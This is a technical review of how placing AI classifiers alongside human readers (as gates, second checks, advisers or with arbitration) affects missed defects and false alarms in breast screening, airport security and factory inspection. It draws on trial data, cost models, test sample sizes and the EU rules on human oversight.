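Warren and colleagues propose giving the AI system earlier mammograms, which human readers already use. The companion study supports this idea. Among women at their first screen, who had no earlier images, the system recalled 7.1% and the first reader 11.8%, and the system found slightly more cancers. At later screens, the system recalled more women than the human readers did. Earlier images could therefore remove some of its false alarms. But if panels dismissed some cancers because they looked unchanged, a system trained on the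 same comparison might learn to pass them too, and would then no longer flag them for the panel.

More accurate marks would help with the 36 women whose cancer the system did not mark, and fewer false marks might help with the 20 who had extra marks. Neither change would have affected what the panel saw for the 24 women whose only mark was on the cancer. For these cases, Warren and colleagues suggest showing the type of abnormality and the system's confidence, and later telling readers which alarms were correct. Readers might wait three years to learn that they had dismissed a cancer.

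A stricter threshold is the easiest way to reduce arbitration, but it also removes some correct alarms and needs regular adjustment. In a live trial at two services, where the AI system's verdicts did not affect care, a threshold based on images from 2016 led the system to flag 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first readers. After about two weeks, the researchers tightened the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%, still above the readers' rate of 4.7% at both services. Newer X-ray machines partly caused the system's high rates. In the retrospective data, it flagged 10.9% of women imaged on one newer model and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor.

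Lehnen and colleagues calculated the effect of changing their system's thresholds so that it ignored some weak alarms on calcifications and flagged more possible masses. It would have flagged 107 of the 115 known cancers instead of 102, but sent 1,759 women to the meeting instead of 1,223. The change would have raised the system's own detection rate without helping the workflow find more of the known cancers, because the human readers had already flagged the extra five.

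Services could also recall women with very high AI scores without arbitration, an option Warren and colleagues mention. For those women, the system would become an automatic-rejection gate. Panels could no longer dismiss its highest-scoring alarms, but how many of the 93 cancers this would have caught depends on their scores, which the panels never saw. O'Hare, writing for Imperial College London, quotes the radiologist Fiona Gilbert as saying that the arbitration results will inform how EDITH, a British trial at 30 sites, handles women whom a reader passes and the AI system flags.

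## The placements compared on the same task

Several studies send the same items through more than one arrangement. This shows the effect of placement better than comparing a gate in one country with a second check in another, where the classifiers, inspectors and items also differ. Most of these studies come from breast screening, where two radiologists often read every mammogram and the service records both verdicts.

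### Seventeen workflows in one Scottish service

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of placements. It describes GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women in the Grampian region of Scotland. Two people read each woman's mammograms, and a third settled disagreements. A single commercial AI system ran in the background, and none of the readers saw its results. The researchers used those results at four thresholds to assess 17 workflows.

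Only one placement ran live. The AI system flagged 1,345 women whom the readers had decided not to recall, and two or three senior readers looked at each woman's mammograms again with the system's marks. They recalled 55 of the women, and 11 of those 55 had cancer. Routine reading had already found cancer in 106 other women.

The researchers used the recorded verdicts to simulate the other placements. In one, a woman was cleared without a second reader if the first reader and the AI system both passed her, and everyone else had normal double reading. The study's main workflow combined this early clearance with the live check.

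| Workflow | How tested | Cancers found | Recalls | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers, with a third for disagreements | Live | 106 | about 490 | baseline |
| First reader and AI clear women together | Simulated | 106 | −12.2% | −37% |
| AI check after double reading | Live | 117 | +11.3% | +6% |
| Both combined | Part live, part simulated | 117 | −0.8% | −31% |

Recalls fell with early clearance and rose with the late check, as expected from how each works. Early clearance affects only women whom the second reader alone would have flagged, so it can only remove recalls, while the late check can only add them. Together, they replaced about 60 recalls that had found no cancer with 55 that found 11 cancers.

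The 31% saving assumes that one person does each late review. It falls to 25% with two people and 19% with three, and the live study used two or three. But counting readings overstates the time late reviews take, because the senior readers finished 63% of them within 30 seconds, while an ordinary mammogram takes about a minute to read.

Two of the simulated workflows differed only in what the first reader and the AI system could do when they agreed, so comparing them isolates the effect of that rule. Under both rules the pair could clear a woman without a second reader, but only under the second could they also recall her. The supplement to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* shows that, at the same AI threshold, recalls were 14.8% below routine reading under the first rule and 1.4% above it under the second, a difference of about 80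 women. Cancers found rose only from 105 to 107, but the second figure is a minimum because some of the women whom the second rule would have recalled never had further tests. We would expect the extra recalls, since a second reader and an arbitrator no longer have the chance to reverse a false alarm.

GEMINI's escape rate is not yet known, because de Vries and colleagues have not followed the women for interval cancers. Early clearance lost none of the cancers that routine reading had found, but nobody knows how many cancers both arrangements missed. The first readers also knew that a colleague would read every mammogram after them, and they might read differently if their agreement with the AI system were final. The results also leave out the roughly 10% of mammograms that the system could not read, so the gains would be smaller across a whole service.

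In London, arbitration panels dismissed 93 cancers that an AI system had flagged. Senior readers may have made the same mistake in Grampian's late reviews, where they dismissed 1,290 women's cases, more than half because nothing had changed noticeably since an earlier mammogram. Only follow-up will show how often they were wrong.

### Four combinations of readers in Stockholm

ScreenTrustCAD tested more of its combinations live. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (2023) that two radiologists and an AI system each judged the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing the others' verdicts. If any of the three flagged a woman, two radiologists who could see the AI system's scores and marks discussed her case and decided whether to recall her. This consensus discussion is a form of arbitration that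 covers every flagged case.

Because every flag led to a real discussion, the researchers could trace what each combination of readers would have sent forward and what happened next:

| Who read the mammograms | Women discussed | Women recalled | Recalled without cancer | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 1,379 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 1,295 | 261 |
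| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 1,447 | 269 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 615 | 246 |

Replacing one radiologist with the AI system increased discussions by 21%, reduced recalls by 4%, and increased the number of cancers found by 4% (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%). Adding the system to both radiologists increased discussions by 46%, recalls by 5%, and cancers found by 8%. Under a pure either-rejects rule, each of the extra discussions would have been a recall, but nearly all of them ended without one.

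The "AI alone" arm is an automatic-clearance gate, because people still decided on every woman the system flagged. As expected under the both-must-reject rule, needless recalls fell by more than half, while the number of cancers found hardly changed because the AI system alone had flagged nearly as many as two radiologists together. But the radiologists in the discussion knew how their colleagues had read the same mammograms. They would not have this information in a service where only the AI system read the mammograms first, and their decisions could be worse.

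A rough calculation from the counts also suggests that the AI system and the radiologists tend to miss the same cancers. The system missed 23 of the 250 cancers found through the radiologists' flags, and the radiologists missed 19 of the 246 found through the system's flags. If their misses were independent, both radiologists and the system would have missed only about two more cancers. The number of cancers left undetected is almost certainly much higher. At the rate in the control group of MASAI, the Swedish randomised trial, about 98 women in a population of this size would develop interval cancers within two years. Even if only a third of those cancers were visible at screening, that would be about 33. Some may be cancers that a reader flagged and the discussion dismissed, but shared misses are the more likely explanation for most of the gap.

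In Stockholm, 1,898 women went to discussion because only the AI system had flagged them. Of these, 87 were recalled and 19 were found to have cancer. That was 100 discussions per extra cancer, compared with 122 late reviews in Grampian and 86 in the German study by Lehnen and colleagues. The number of recalls per extra cancer varied much more, from about 5 in Stockholm and Grampian to 15 in Germany. This was mainly because the German meeting recalled 17% of the women whom only the AI system had flagged, while the other two groups recalled 4% to 5%.

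A later analysis of ScreenTrustCAD shows how much the source of a flag mattered. The first two columns of figures come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, and multiplying them gives the third:

| Who flagged the woman | Recalled after discussion | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 discussions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
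| Both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* attributes the low recall rate for AI flags to distrust, because 22% of the women recalled after those flags had cancer. That figure may partly reflect strictness, since a group that recalls only the most suspicious cases will find cancer in a larger share of them. The last column, which shows cancers found per discussion, partly avoids this problem. An AI flag led to about twice as many cancers being found per discussion as a flag from a single radiologist, although it was a third as likely to lead to a recall. Recalling more of the women flagged by AI and fewer of those flagged by a single radiologist would probably have found more cancers for the same number of recalls.

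Dembrower and colleagues offer an explanation that does not depend on distrust of machines. When only the AI system had flagged a woman, the people in the discussion knew that two radiologists had passed her, but when only one radiologist had flagged her, they knew that the other radiologist and the AI system had passed her. They may have counted the human verdicts and given the AI system's too little weight. If so, the study underestimates how many cancers the system could help to find.

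The design cannot compare escape rates between the four combinations. All the women went through all three readings, so each later cancer counts in all four combinations.

### Pooled results by placement

The meta-analysis by Sossavi and colleagues combines 13 studies covering about 1.03 million screens and groups them by what the AI system did. A ratio above 1 means more cancers found, or more women recalled, than with the service's usual reading.

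| Placement | Studies | Cancers found, ratio (95% interval) | Recalls, ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 5 | 1.02 (0.98 to 1.07) | 0.89 (0.82 to 0.96) |
| Second reader | 6 | 0.98 (0.92 to 1.05) | 1.12 (0.90 to 1.39) |
| Overlay | 2 | 1.31 (0.90 to 1.91) | 0.97 (0.72 to 1.31) |

Only the fall in recalls under triage is statistically clear. Recalls fell because most of the triage schemes cleared low-scoring mammograms automatically, which removed the false alarms people would have raised on them.

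The detection ratio under triage was near 1 largely because, according to Sossavi and colleagues, each study had chosen its threshold to preserve the programme's existing sensitivity. Two of the studies used AI only to clear mammograms, which cannot add detections, and both found fewer cancers (121 instead of 127 in one, 172 instead of 173 in the other).

The ratio for overlays is high partly because an overlay adds to the existing human opinions, whereas an AI second reader replaces one. We would therefore expect an overlay to find more cancers even if the two systems were equally good. Both overlay studies also compared periods before and after the software was introduced, so other changes may have contributed. The interval is wide enough to include a 10% loss.

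Nine of the 13 studies simulated results from past verdicts, so they left out any change in how people read. The literature search ended in January 2024, and one study used a system published in 2019, so the figures describe older classifiers. Some of the workload figures need checking against the original studies. The meta-analysis lists a 21% fall in arbitration when AI replaced one reader in ScreenTrustCAD, but the trial's counts show a 21% rise.

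#### A test of the either-rejects rule

One of the pooled studies, on 17,884 German mammograms, simulated the either-rejects rule without arbitration, counting a woman as recalled if either the first reader or the AI system flagged her. This nearly doubled recalls compared with using two human readers, from 2,390 to 4,551, and the number of cancers found stayed at 115.

Both results are possible under the formula. The false-reject rate rises to about 25% if, for example, the first reader wrongly flags 10% of healthy women and the AI system independently flags 17%. The AI system replaced a second human who had already been catching some of the first reader's misses, so it could reduce escapes only by catching more of them than that person did, and it caught the same number.

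The doubling is an upper limit, however, because the figure for two humans came after a consensus meeting had dismissed some of their flags, and the researchers did not simulate a meeting for the AI system's flags. The Stockholm results show how many flags a meeting can dismiss. The mammograms were also unusual, with a 13% recall rate even before the AI system was involved.

A Turkish study in the same meta-analysis had the opposite result with the same rule. Its researchers tried three placements of one AI system on 18,421 examinations:

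| Arrangement | Cancers found per 1,000 | Recall rate | Initial human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 3.69 | 6.34% | baseline |
| Recall if the first reader or AI flags the woman | 4.56 | 6.12% | −50% |
| Second reader checks everyone flagged | 5.48 | 5.91% | −23% |
| AI clears low scores, recalls high scores, one person reads the rest | 5.43 | 4.48% | −70% |

Here, the either-rejects rule produced slightly fewer recalls than two human readers. It counted only the AI system's highest category of alarm, which added few false flags. The third arrangement also counted a middle category, and this must explain its higher detection rate, because having a human check flagged cases cannot increase the number of cancers detected. The arrangements in the table therefore differ in threshold as well as placement. The researchers also chose the main threshold after seeing the test results,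 which tends to make the AI system look better than it is.

*Breast cancer screening with digital breast tomosynthesis* reports results closer to what the arithmetic predicts. It simulated several uses of one AI system on 14,772 examinations from Malmö that used tomosynthesis, a layered form of X-ray. Two human readers found 8.60 cancers per 1,000 and recalled 3.60% of women. When the AI system cleared about half of the examinations and two people read the rest, detection fell to 8.19 per 1,000 and recalls fell to 2.81%. When it replaced one of the readers, detection fell by about as much, to 8.12, but recalls rose slightly to 3.80%. Both options halved the initial readings, so the gate was the better use of the classifier in this cohort, which came from a single centre and a single type of machine.

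Changing only the threshold can change the recall rate as much as changing the placement. In the Danish study with simulated arbitrators, the AI system replaced one reader in two versions that differed only in threshold. Sossavi and colleagues report recall rates of 3.36% and 2.71% for these versions, compared with 2.70% for two human readers. Arbitrations rose by 78% with the first threshold and by 38% with the second, stricter one. Both increases are substantial, which agrees with the real arbitrations in London.

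#### Newer screening studies

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026), which covers studies published up to the end of 2025, adds better evidence on overlays. The evidence comes from AI-STREAM, a prospective study in Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram. The cancer detection rate was 13.8% higher with the overlay (5.70 per 1,000 against 5.01), and recalls did not change significantly. This supports the direction of the earlier overlay result but suggests a smaller gain.

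Across five studies that introduced AI without randomisation or paired readings, detection was 22% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 8% to 37%). The largest followed 463,094 women in Germany, and its radiologists chose whether to use the software. Ciurescu and colleagues suspect that differences between the groups explain part of the gain, because radiologists who choose AI may differ in experience or workload. They advise programmes to rely on a study whose reading system matches their own, and conclude that recalls depend on the threshold and the arbitration rule rather than the algorithm. In one British programme they cite, using the supplier's preset threshold would have meant recalling 48.3% of women. Local calibration cut this to 13.0%, but a software upgrade on the X-ray machines then roughly tripled the recall rate.

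### Shared inspection in factory experiments

Long before these screening trials, Jiang, Gramopadhye and colleagues (2003) compared three industrial inspection systems on the same task in *Evaluation of best system performance*. In the first, a person did everything. In the second, a computer searched for possible defects and a person decided which were real. In the third, the person and the computer shared both the search and the decision, and this system performed best.

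The order makes sense if search is the step most likely to fail. When the computer does all the searching, a defect it overlooks may never reach the person, as with an automatic-clearance gate. A shared search gives each defect two chances of being found. As in the airport experiment by Hättenschwiler and colleagues, performance was better when a person did not have sole control over the final decision.

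Jiang and colleagues also varied the computer's response bias, which corresponds to its threshold, and inspection was most accurate at the "risky" setting. In signal detection research, "risky" usually means flagging items readily. If that is the meaning here, the result fits the earlier calculation that a classifier should flag items on less evidence when a person will review them. It seems to conflict with the cry-wolf effect in airport screeners, who acted on fewer alarms as false ones became more common. Prevalence is a likely reason for the difference, because laboratory inspectors usually see defects much more often than screeners see bombs.

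Mital, Govindaraju and Subramani (1998), in *A comparison between manual and hybrid methods in parts inspection*, had earlier found that a hybrid method took substantially less time and caused fewer errors than manual inspection. We can infer little about today's classifiers from either experiment. Jiang and colleagues started from the view that people still outperformed machines in most accept-or-reject tasks. With a much stronger machine, sharing the decision with a person could make the results worse.

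### Combinations of people and AI across many tasks

Research on human-AI combinations in general suggests that this loss is common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to gather and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They report differences in performance as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference in standard deviations. Combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, combinations did worse than the better of the person and the AI working separately (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

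The analysis excludes simple classifiers, so it applies to inspection only indirectly. The same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis covered mostly older, non-generative AI and found similar results, with values of 0.64 and −0.23. On average, a person and an AI together did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Bartlett and McCarley's results fit this pattern, since their volunteers made a good aid's answers worse.

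These averages mostly describe the classifier as an adviser. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, point out that the 2024 studies all required people to interact with an AI system's output. When researchers instead combine independent human and AI judgements by a statistical rule, gains over either alone are well documented. A negative average for advice therefore doesn't count against a blinded second check. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they did not assign the division of labour at random. Their measure reduces performance to a single number, so it cannot show whether a combination let through more defects or made more false rejects.

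The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. Berger and colleagues re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that a typical one had a single session of 30 trials and no practice. Only 10 studies told any participants the correct answers during the task. Human-AI combinations did slightly better than the better partner alone when participants got this feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly worse when they didn't (g = −0.17), although either true effect could be zero.

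The difference was larger when the AI system explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. If feedback does cause the difference, this is a particular problem for inspection, because inspectors seldom hear about the defects they passed.

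## Choosing a placement and testing it

A plant can't choose a placement from other organisations' results alone, because the best one depends on its own boards, people and costs. But choosing between the two simple rules takes less information than it might seem.

### The break-even cost of an escape

The either-rejects and both-must-reject rules give different results only for disputed boards. On the example line, these are 26 defective boards and 673 good ones, so the either-rejects rule prevents 26 escapes at the price of 673 false rejects. Let C be the cost of an escape, counted in false rejects. The either-rejects rule is cheaper if C is greater than K, where:

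K = good boards in dispute ÷ defective boards in dispute

Here K is 673 ÷ 26, or about 26. To estimate K, a plant only has to establish the true condition of the disputed boards. The defects that both checks missed, which are the hardest to find, do not affect K. The 33,819 security X-rays in *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* give a K of about 4, and the study's implausible count of zero shared misses does not affect that figure.

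The cost of an escape depends on what happens afterwards. Chevalier and Wein (1997), in *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly*, modelled a Hewlett-Packard plant that put its boards through several tests in turn. A defect that reached a customer cost the plant a field repair, the repair of the returned board and some goodwill. False rejects were expensive too. Technicians had to rule out every possible fault before calling an alarm false, so the model gives a false reject the same cost as the repair of a real defect. In the model, a test should reject a board if:

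probability that the board is defective > cost of repair now ÷ expected cost of passing a defect on

A good later test lowers the expected cost of missing a defect at the first test. Suppose a repair costs $50 at the first test. The second test catches 90% of the remaining defects, which cost $150 each to repair, and the other 10% reach customers and cost $5,000 each. Missing a defect at the first test then costs $635 on average. That is $585 more than repairing it there, or about as much as 12 false rejects at $50 each. Without the second test, the difference would be $4,950, or 99 false rejects. With a K of 26, the both-must-reject rule is therefore cheaper than the either-rejects rule in a plant with the second test, but more expensive in a plant without it.

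In screening, where the harm from errors is not mainly financial, it is easier to ask whether a given K is acceptable. If K is 26, a programme has to decide whether to accept recalling 26 more healthy women for each extra cancer that the either-rejects rule finds.

### Adding arbitration

Suppose each arbitration costs a tenth of a false reject. The total costs on the example line, in false rejects, are:

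| Arrangement | Total cost | If C is 2 | If C is 50 | If C is 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both-must-reject | 28C + 10 | 66 | 1,410 | 5,610 |
| Arbitration of disagreements | 7.2C + 93 | 108 | 453 | 1,533 |
| Either-rejects | 2C + 683 | 687 | 783 | 1,083 |

Arbitration is cheapest if an escape costs between about 4 and 113 false rejects. Below that range the both-must-reject rule is cheapest, and above it the either-rejects rule is. With D defective and G good boards in dispute, an arbitrator with escape rate e₃ and false-reject rate f₃, and a cost of a per arbitration, the limits are:

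lower limit = [f₃G + a(G + D)] ÷ [(1 − e₃)D]

upper limit = [(1 − f₃)G − a(G + D)] ÷ (e₃D)

The range narrows as arbitration becomes more expensive. On this line, it shrinks to the single point K when an arbitration costs about 0.75 times as much as a false reject. Above that cost, one of the simple rules is always cheaper than arbitrating.

Changing one assumption at a time moves the limits as follows:

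| Assumption | K | Arbitration is cheapest if C is between |
|---|---|---|
| Running example | 26 | 4 and 113 |
| Prevalence of 0.1% | 261 | 39 and 1,149 |
| Prevalence of 5% | 5 | 0.9 and 21 |
| Both miss 4 defective boards, not 2 | 31 | 4.7 and 134 |
| Both reject 50 good boards, not 10 | 23 | 3.5 and 100 |
| Arbitrator misses half of the disputed defects | 26 | 6 and 45 |

Defect prevalence has by far the largest effect. When defects are ten times rarer, there are about ten times as many disputed good boards for each disputed defective one, so rejecting a board on a single verdict makes sense only if escapes are extremely costly. The table holds the error rates fixed, although people tend to miss more defects when they are rare.

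Shared misses raise K because they leave fewer disputed defects for the either-rejects rule to catch, while shared false alarms lower it. With both, K would be about 27, close to its original value. Shared errors still do harm, because each rule then produces more of the errors it is meant to prevent.

Arbitration is worthwhile over a much narrower range of cost ratios if the arbitrator dismisses many real defects. The London panels dismissed 76% of the AI system's correct flags on cancers that doctors diagnosed later. On the example line, an arbitrator who missed 76% of the disputed defects would be worth using only if an escape cost between 13 and 30 times as much as a false reject.

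These figures leave out the cost of ordinary inspections, which affects the comparison between gates. If an inspection costs a fiftieth as much as a false reject, or a fifth as much as an arbitration, automatic clearance saves the equivalent of 177 false rejects over automatic rejection because it needs 8,830 fewer inspections. The escape cost at which the two gates break even then rises from 26 to 33 false rejects. Arbitration, in which the operator inspects every board, becomes cheaper than automatic clearance only when an escape costs more than about 13 false rejects.

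Published cost models for factories do not yet fully cover the choice of placement. In *An MILP Model for Optimizing Quality Inspection Allocation with Technology Selection*, Ronchi, Cafarella and colleagues (2025) model the choice at each station between a person, a person with a hand-held camera and a fully automatic system. They leave out stations where a person and a robot both inspect, because that would require a detailed study of how the two interact. Missing data can also be an obstacle. Chevalier and Wein gathered large amounts of data but still could not estimate the inputs well enough to find the best policy. In limited calculations, the rougher policy they derived still clearly outperformed the plant's old one. A plant does not need a precise C either, as long as it knows which side of the limits C falls on.

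### A threshold for each placement

If the example classifier works alone, its threshold is the best one for a plant where an escape costs about 58 false rejects. At the same cost, the best threshold for a gate is very different, because the classifier's verdict then affects the outcome for only some of the boards. If the operator's error rates stay fixed and the errors are independent, the signal detection formulas give:

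| Placement | Boards whose outcome depends on the classifier | Share of them defective | Good boards the classifier should flag | Defective boards it should miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | All 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Automatic rejection | 9,722 that the operator would pass | 0.2% | 1.4% | 23% |
| Automatic clearance | 278 that the operator would reject | 29% | 35% | 0.6% |

A classifier with a veto should therefore flag few boards, but the same classifier in a clearance gate should flag more than a third of the good boards.

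Adjusting the solo threshold reduces total error, measured in equivalent false rejects, from 800 to 605 under automatic rejection and from 1,639 to 1,259 under automatic clearance. The adjusted clearance gate also sends the operator about 3,570 boards instead of 585. If each extra inspection counts as a fiftieth of a false reject, the added inspections offset about 60 of the 380 saved.

The right threshold for an adviser depends on how operators respond to its advice. If they reject nearly everything it flags, it works like a veto and needs the higher threshold. If they hardly look at unflagged boards, it works like a clearance gate and needs the lower one. If operators weighed every alarm perfectly, the solo threshold would happen to bring the cost on this line within 1% of the lowest possible, but real operators don't. Their responses can also change with the threshold, as when airport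 screeners complied with a larger share of alarms from a detector with a higher threshold. A plant therefore has to try several thresholds with its own operators and compare their final decisions.

### Testing the whole line

Separate tests of the classifier and the operator are not enough to predict how they will perform together. Even if each one's error rates are known exactly, the line's escape rate also depends on how often they miss the same defects. The operator's error rates may also change when the classifier alters the mix of boards the operator sees or shows its marks. Chevalier and Wein had a similar problem with a sequence of tests. The boards that reached each test depended on the limits at earlier tests, so gathering the right data would probably have required an experiment with every possible policy.

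The most direct test is to plant boards with known defects at the start of the line and count how many are accepted. The staff, software and pace of work should be the same as in normal production, and the planted boards should go through the classifier as well as past the operator. Planting too many at once would spoil the test, because a higher defect rate might make operators more alert than usual. Adding 149 defective boards to a batch of 10,000 would raise the rate from 1% to about 2.5%. Planting 10 per batch would keep it at about 1.1%, but the test would take 15 batches.

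Threat image projection tests an airport's combined system only if the software inserts the threat before the classifier analyses the scan. If the software inserts it afterwards, the classifier has no chance to flag it, and the result measures only the officer's performance. A projected threat may also look artificial. CASRA, which measures screeners' performance with both projected images and covert tests, lists 2025 studies on such artefacts and on whether projection results measure performance reliably and validly. In a covert test, someone takes a real test object through the checkpoint, which tests the scanner, the classifier and the officer together.

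Planted defects show how the line handles the kinds of defects its engineers thought of. To find others, someone can re-inspect a random sample of passed boards, preferably mixed with some rejected ones so the inspector cannot tell which are which. The sample must be large, because only about one passed board in 350 is defective under the both-must-reject rule, and about one in 4,600 under the either-rejects rule. A second visual inspection will also tend to miss the same difficult defects as the first, so its count of missed defects is a minimum. An electrical test or a different kind of imaging would be a better reference.

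If the classifier is an adviser, the software should also log the operator's verdicts before and after the advice on a random sample of boards. Doing this for every board would change the placement, since operators would always search before seeing the classifier's marks.

### How many defects a test needs

Suppose a plant wants to show that its escape rate is below 2%. If the true rate were 2%, the chance that n planted defects would all be caught is 0.98ⁿ. That chance first falls below 5% when n is 149. If none of 149 known defects escapes, the plant can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%. More generally:

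n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

where p is the rate the plant wants to rule out. For small rates, n is about 3 ÷ p. One escape does not have to end the test if the plant has planned for it, but the plant then needs 236 defects, and for two escapes it needs 313.

A line has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. A line with a true escape rate of 1% would catch all 149 defects only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.2% would do so 74% of the time.

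Comparing two placements takes far more defects than checking one against a limit. A plant would need about 1,140 defects for each placement to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between escape rates of 2% and 4% at the usual 5% significance level. It might need fewer if the same boards went through both.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble ordinary work. Running one defective board through the line 149 times mostly shows how the line handles that board, and testing one operator shows little about the others. To rule out a 2% escape rate for each of five defect types, the plant needs 149 defects of each type, or 745 in total. Waiting for natural defects is slower, because at a prevalence of 1%, finding 149 would take about 14,900 boards, and someone would have to establish the true condition of every board.

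### What changes after launch

A test measures the line's performance only on the day it is run. Afterwards the lamps may dim, a supplier may change a component, and operators get used to the classifier. Some of these changes show up quickly in routine figures, but others hardly show up at all. On the example line, the classifier flags 585 boards in 10,000, give or take about 23 by chance. If its false-reject rate rose from 5% to 6%, it would flag about 684, and a supervisor would notice within one batch. If its escape rate doubled from 10% to 20%, it would flag about 575, which looks like ordinary variation. The number of confirmed defects that the operator found and the classifier missed would be a better warning, because it would rise from 8 to 16. A plant with a clearance gate does not have that number unless someone also inspects a sample of the cleared boards.

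| Change | Log figures that reveal it |
|---|---|
| Different images or products | Flag rate, scores and confirmed false alarms, split by camera, product and software version; confirmed defects that only the operator found |
| Rising trust | Share of planted defects without an alarm that operators pass; time spent on unflagged boards |
| Inspectors losing practice | d′ from verdicts given before advice, or in sessions without the classifier |
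| Items the classifier cannot read | Share of items with no result, split by product and machine; escape rate among them |

Operators may agree with the classifier more often because they trust it too much or because it has improved. Planting defects with the alarm switched off helps distinguish the two. If operators pass more of these defects than before but judge boards just as accurately without advice, they are probably relying on the classifier too much. If their unaided accuracy has also fallen, they may be out of practice. Regular sessions without the classifier would measure unaided accuracy and give operators some of the practice they have lost.

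Unreadable items can undo much of the benefit of a second check. Suppose the classifier cannot read 10% of boards, roughly the share of mammograms the AI system in the Grampian study could not process. If the operator alone judges those boards, escapes under the either-rejects rule rise from 2 to about 3.8. On a line with automatic clearance, it is important that the software does not treat a missing result as a pass. Sending unreadable boards to the operator would give about 27 escapes, and clearing them would give about 35.

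Some errors become visible only when someone reviews many results together. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the compliance adviser Sachin Bhandari describes a drug manufacturer whose AI tool rated the risk of production incidents. Quality staff approved every rating, and each looked reasonable on its own. Only a review of several months' ratings showed that one site never received a "high". The developers had trained the model on a site that made sterile products, and it gave low scores to incidents at a packaging site because their descriptions lacked words such as "sterile".

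### Rules for human review in aviation security

European aviation law partly determines the placement. For example, airports must resolve explosives alarms by a further search. For items carried by people other than passengers, such as airport staff, the European Commission allows airports to combine software that detects prohibited items with an explosives detection system. If a screener cannot determine whether an item contains anything prohibited, the airport must reject it or screen it again until the screener is satisfied. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) later amended the aviation rules on access, cargo and airport supplies, but left the chapter on passengers and cabin baggage unchanged.

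Software approval does not cover the whole inspection workflow. A list updated in July by the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC, 2026) specifies the software version, scanner and tray models for an approved detection system. Bielby (2026), in *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification*, reports that one such approval covers alarm-only screening. An airport still has to test how its own officers perform with the system. *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (EU Global Threats programme, 2026) reports an independent assessment that calls for greater clarity about performance and testing standards for such software.

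### The draft rules for drug manufacturing

Drug manufacturers in Europe follow a code of good manufacturing practice, and regulators plan to add an annex on AI, which is still a draft. The consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online, which confirmed in November 2026 that the annex was not yet final. The European Medicines Agency had hoped to finish it by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 as the publication date.

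The draft *Annex 22* from PIC/S, an international scheme of drug-manufacturing inspectorates, covers models that do not learn during use and always give the same output for the same input. It excludes generative AI from critical uses, although the European Medicines Agency is considering whether to change this after the consultation.

Under the draft, a manufacturer cannot justify testing a model less merely by having a person make the decision with the model's help. If it does test less for that reason, it should set out the operator's responsibility in writing, monitor operators' training and consistency as it would for any manual process, and keep records. Depending on the risk, someone may have to review or test every output.

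Several other clauses match the tests described above. The test set should be large enough to give adequate statistical confidence for each subgroup, and manufacturers should generally not test a model on physical objects that they used to train it. They should monitor the model's performance and any drift in its inputs, and consider having the model return "undecided" when its confidence is very low. They should also consider a new test when the process, the inspected objects or the model changes.

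Under one clause, the model's acceptance criteria should be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. This could mislead a manufacturer that applied it to the model alone. The example classifier misses 10% of defects and the operator misses 20%, so the classifier would meet the criterion for escapes. But if the plant used it as an automatic-clearance gate in front of that operator, escapes would rise from 20% to 28% of defects. The comparison protects against this only if the manufacturer makes it for the whole line.

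### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, but these rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

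Many factory classifiers will fall outside these rules. Under the same regulation, AI used solely for aspects of quality control unrelated to safety does not perform a safety function. This would include a classifier that looks for cosmetic scratches, provided its failure would not endanger people or property. For AI in machinery, the Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery regulation by August 2028. The Act applies to airports indirectly, through the European Commission's *Article 102*, which since July 2026 has required the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes technical rules for AI in aviation-security equipment.

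The European Commission's *Article 14* contains the oversight requirement. Providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate and proportionate, understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article does not prescribe a gate, an adviser or a second check, and it sets no limit on the errors that a person and a system may make together.

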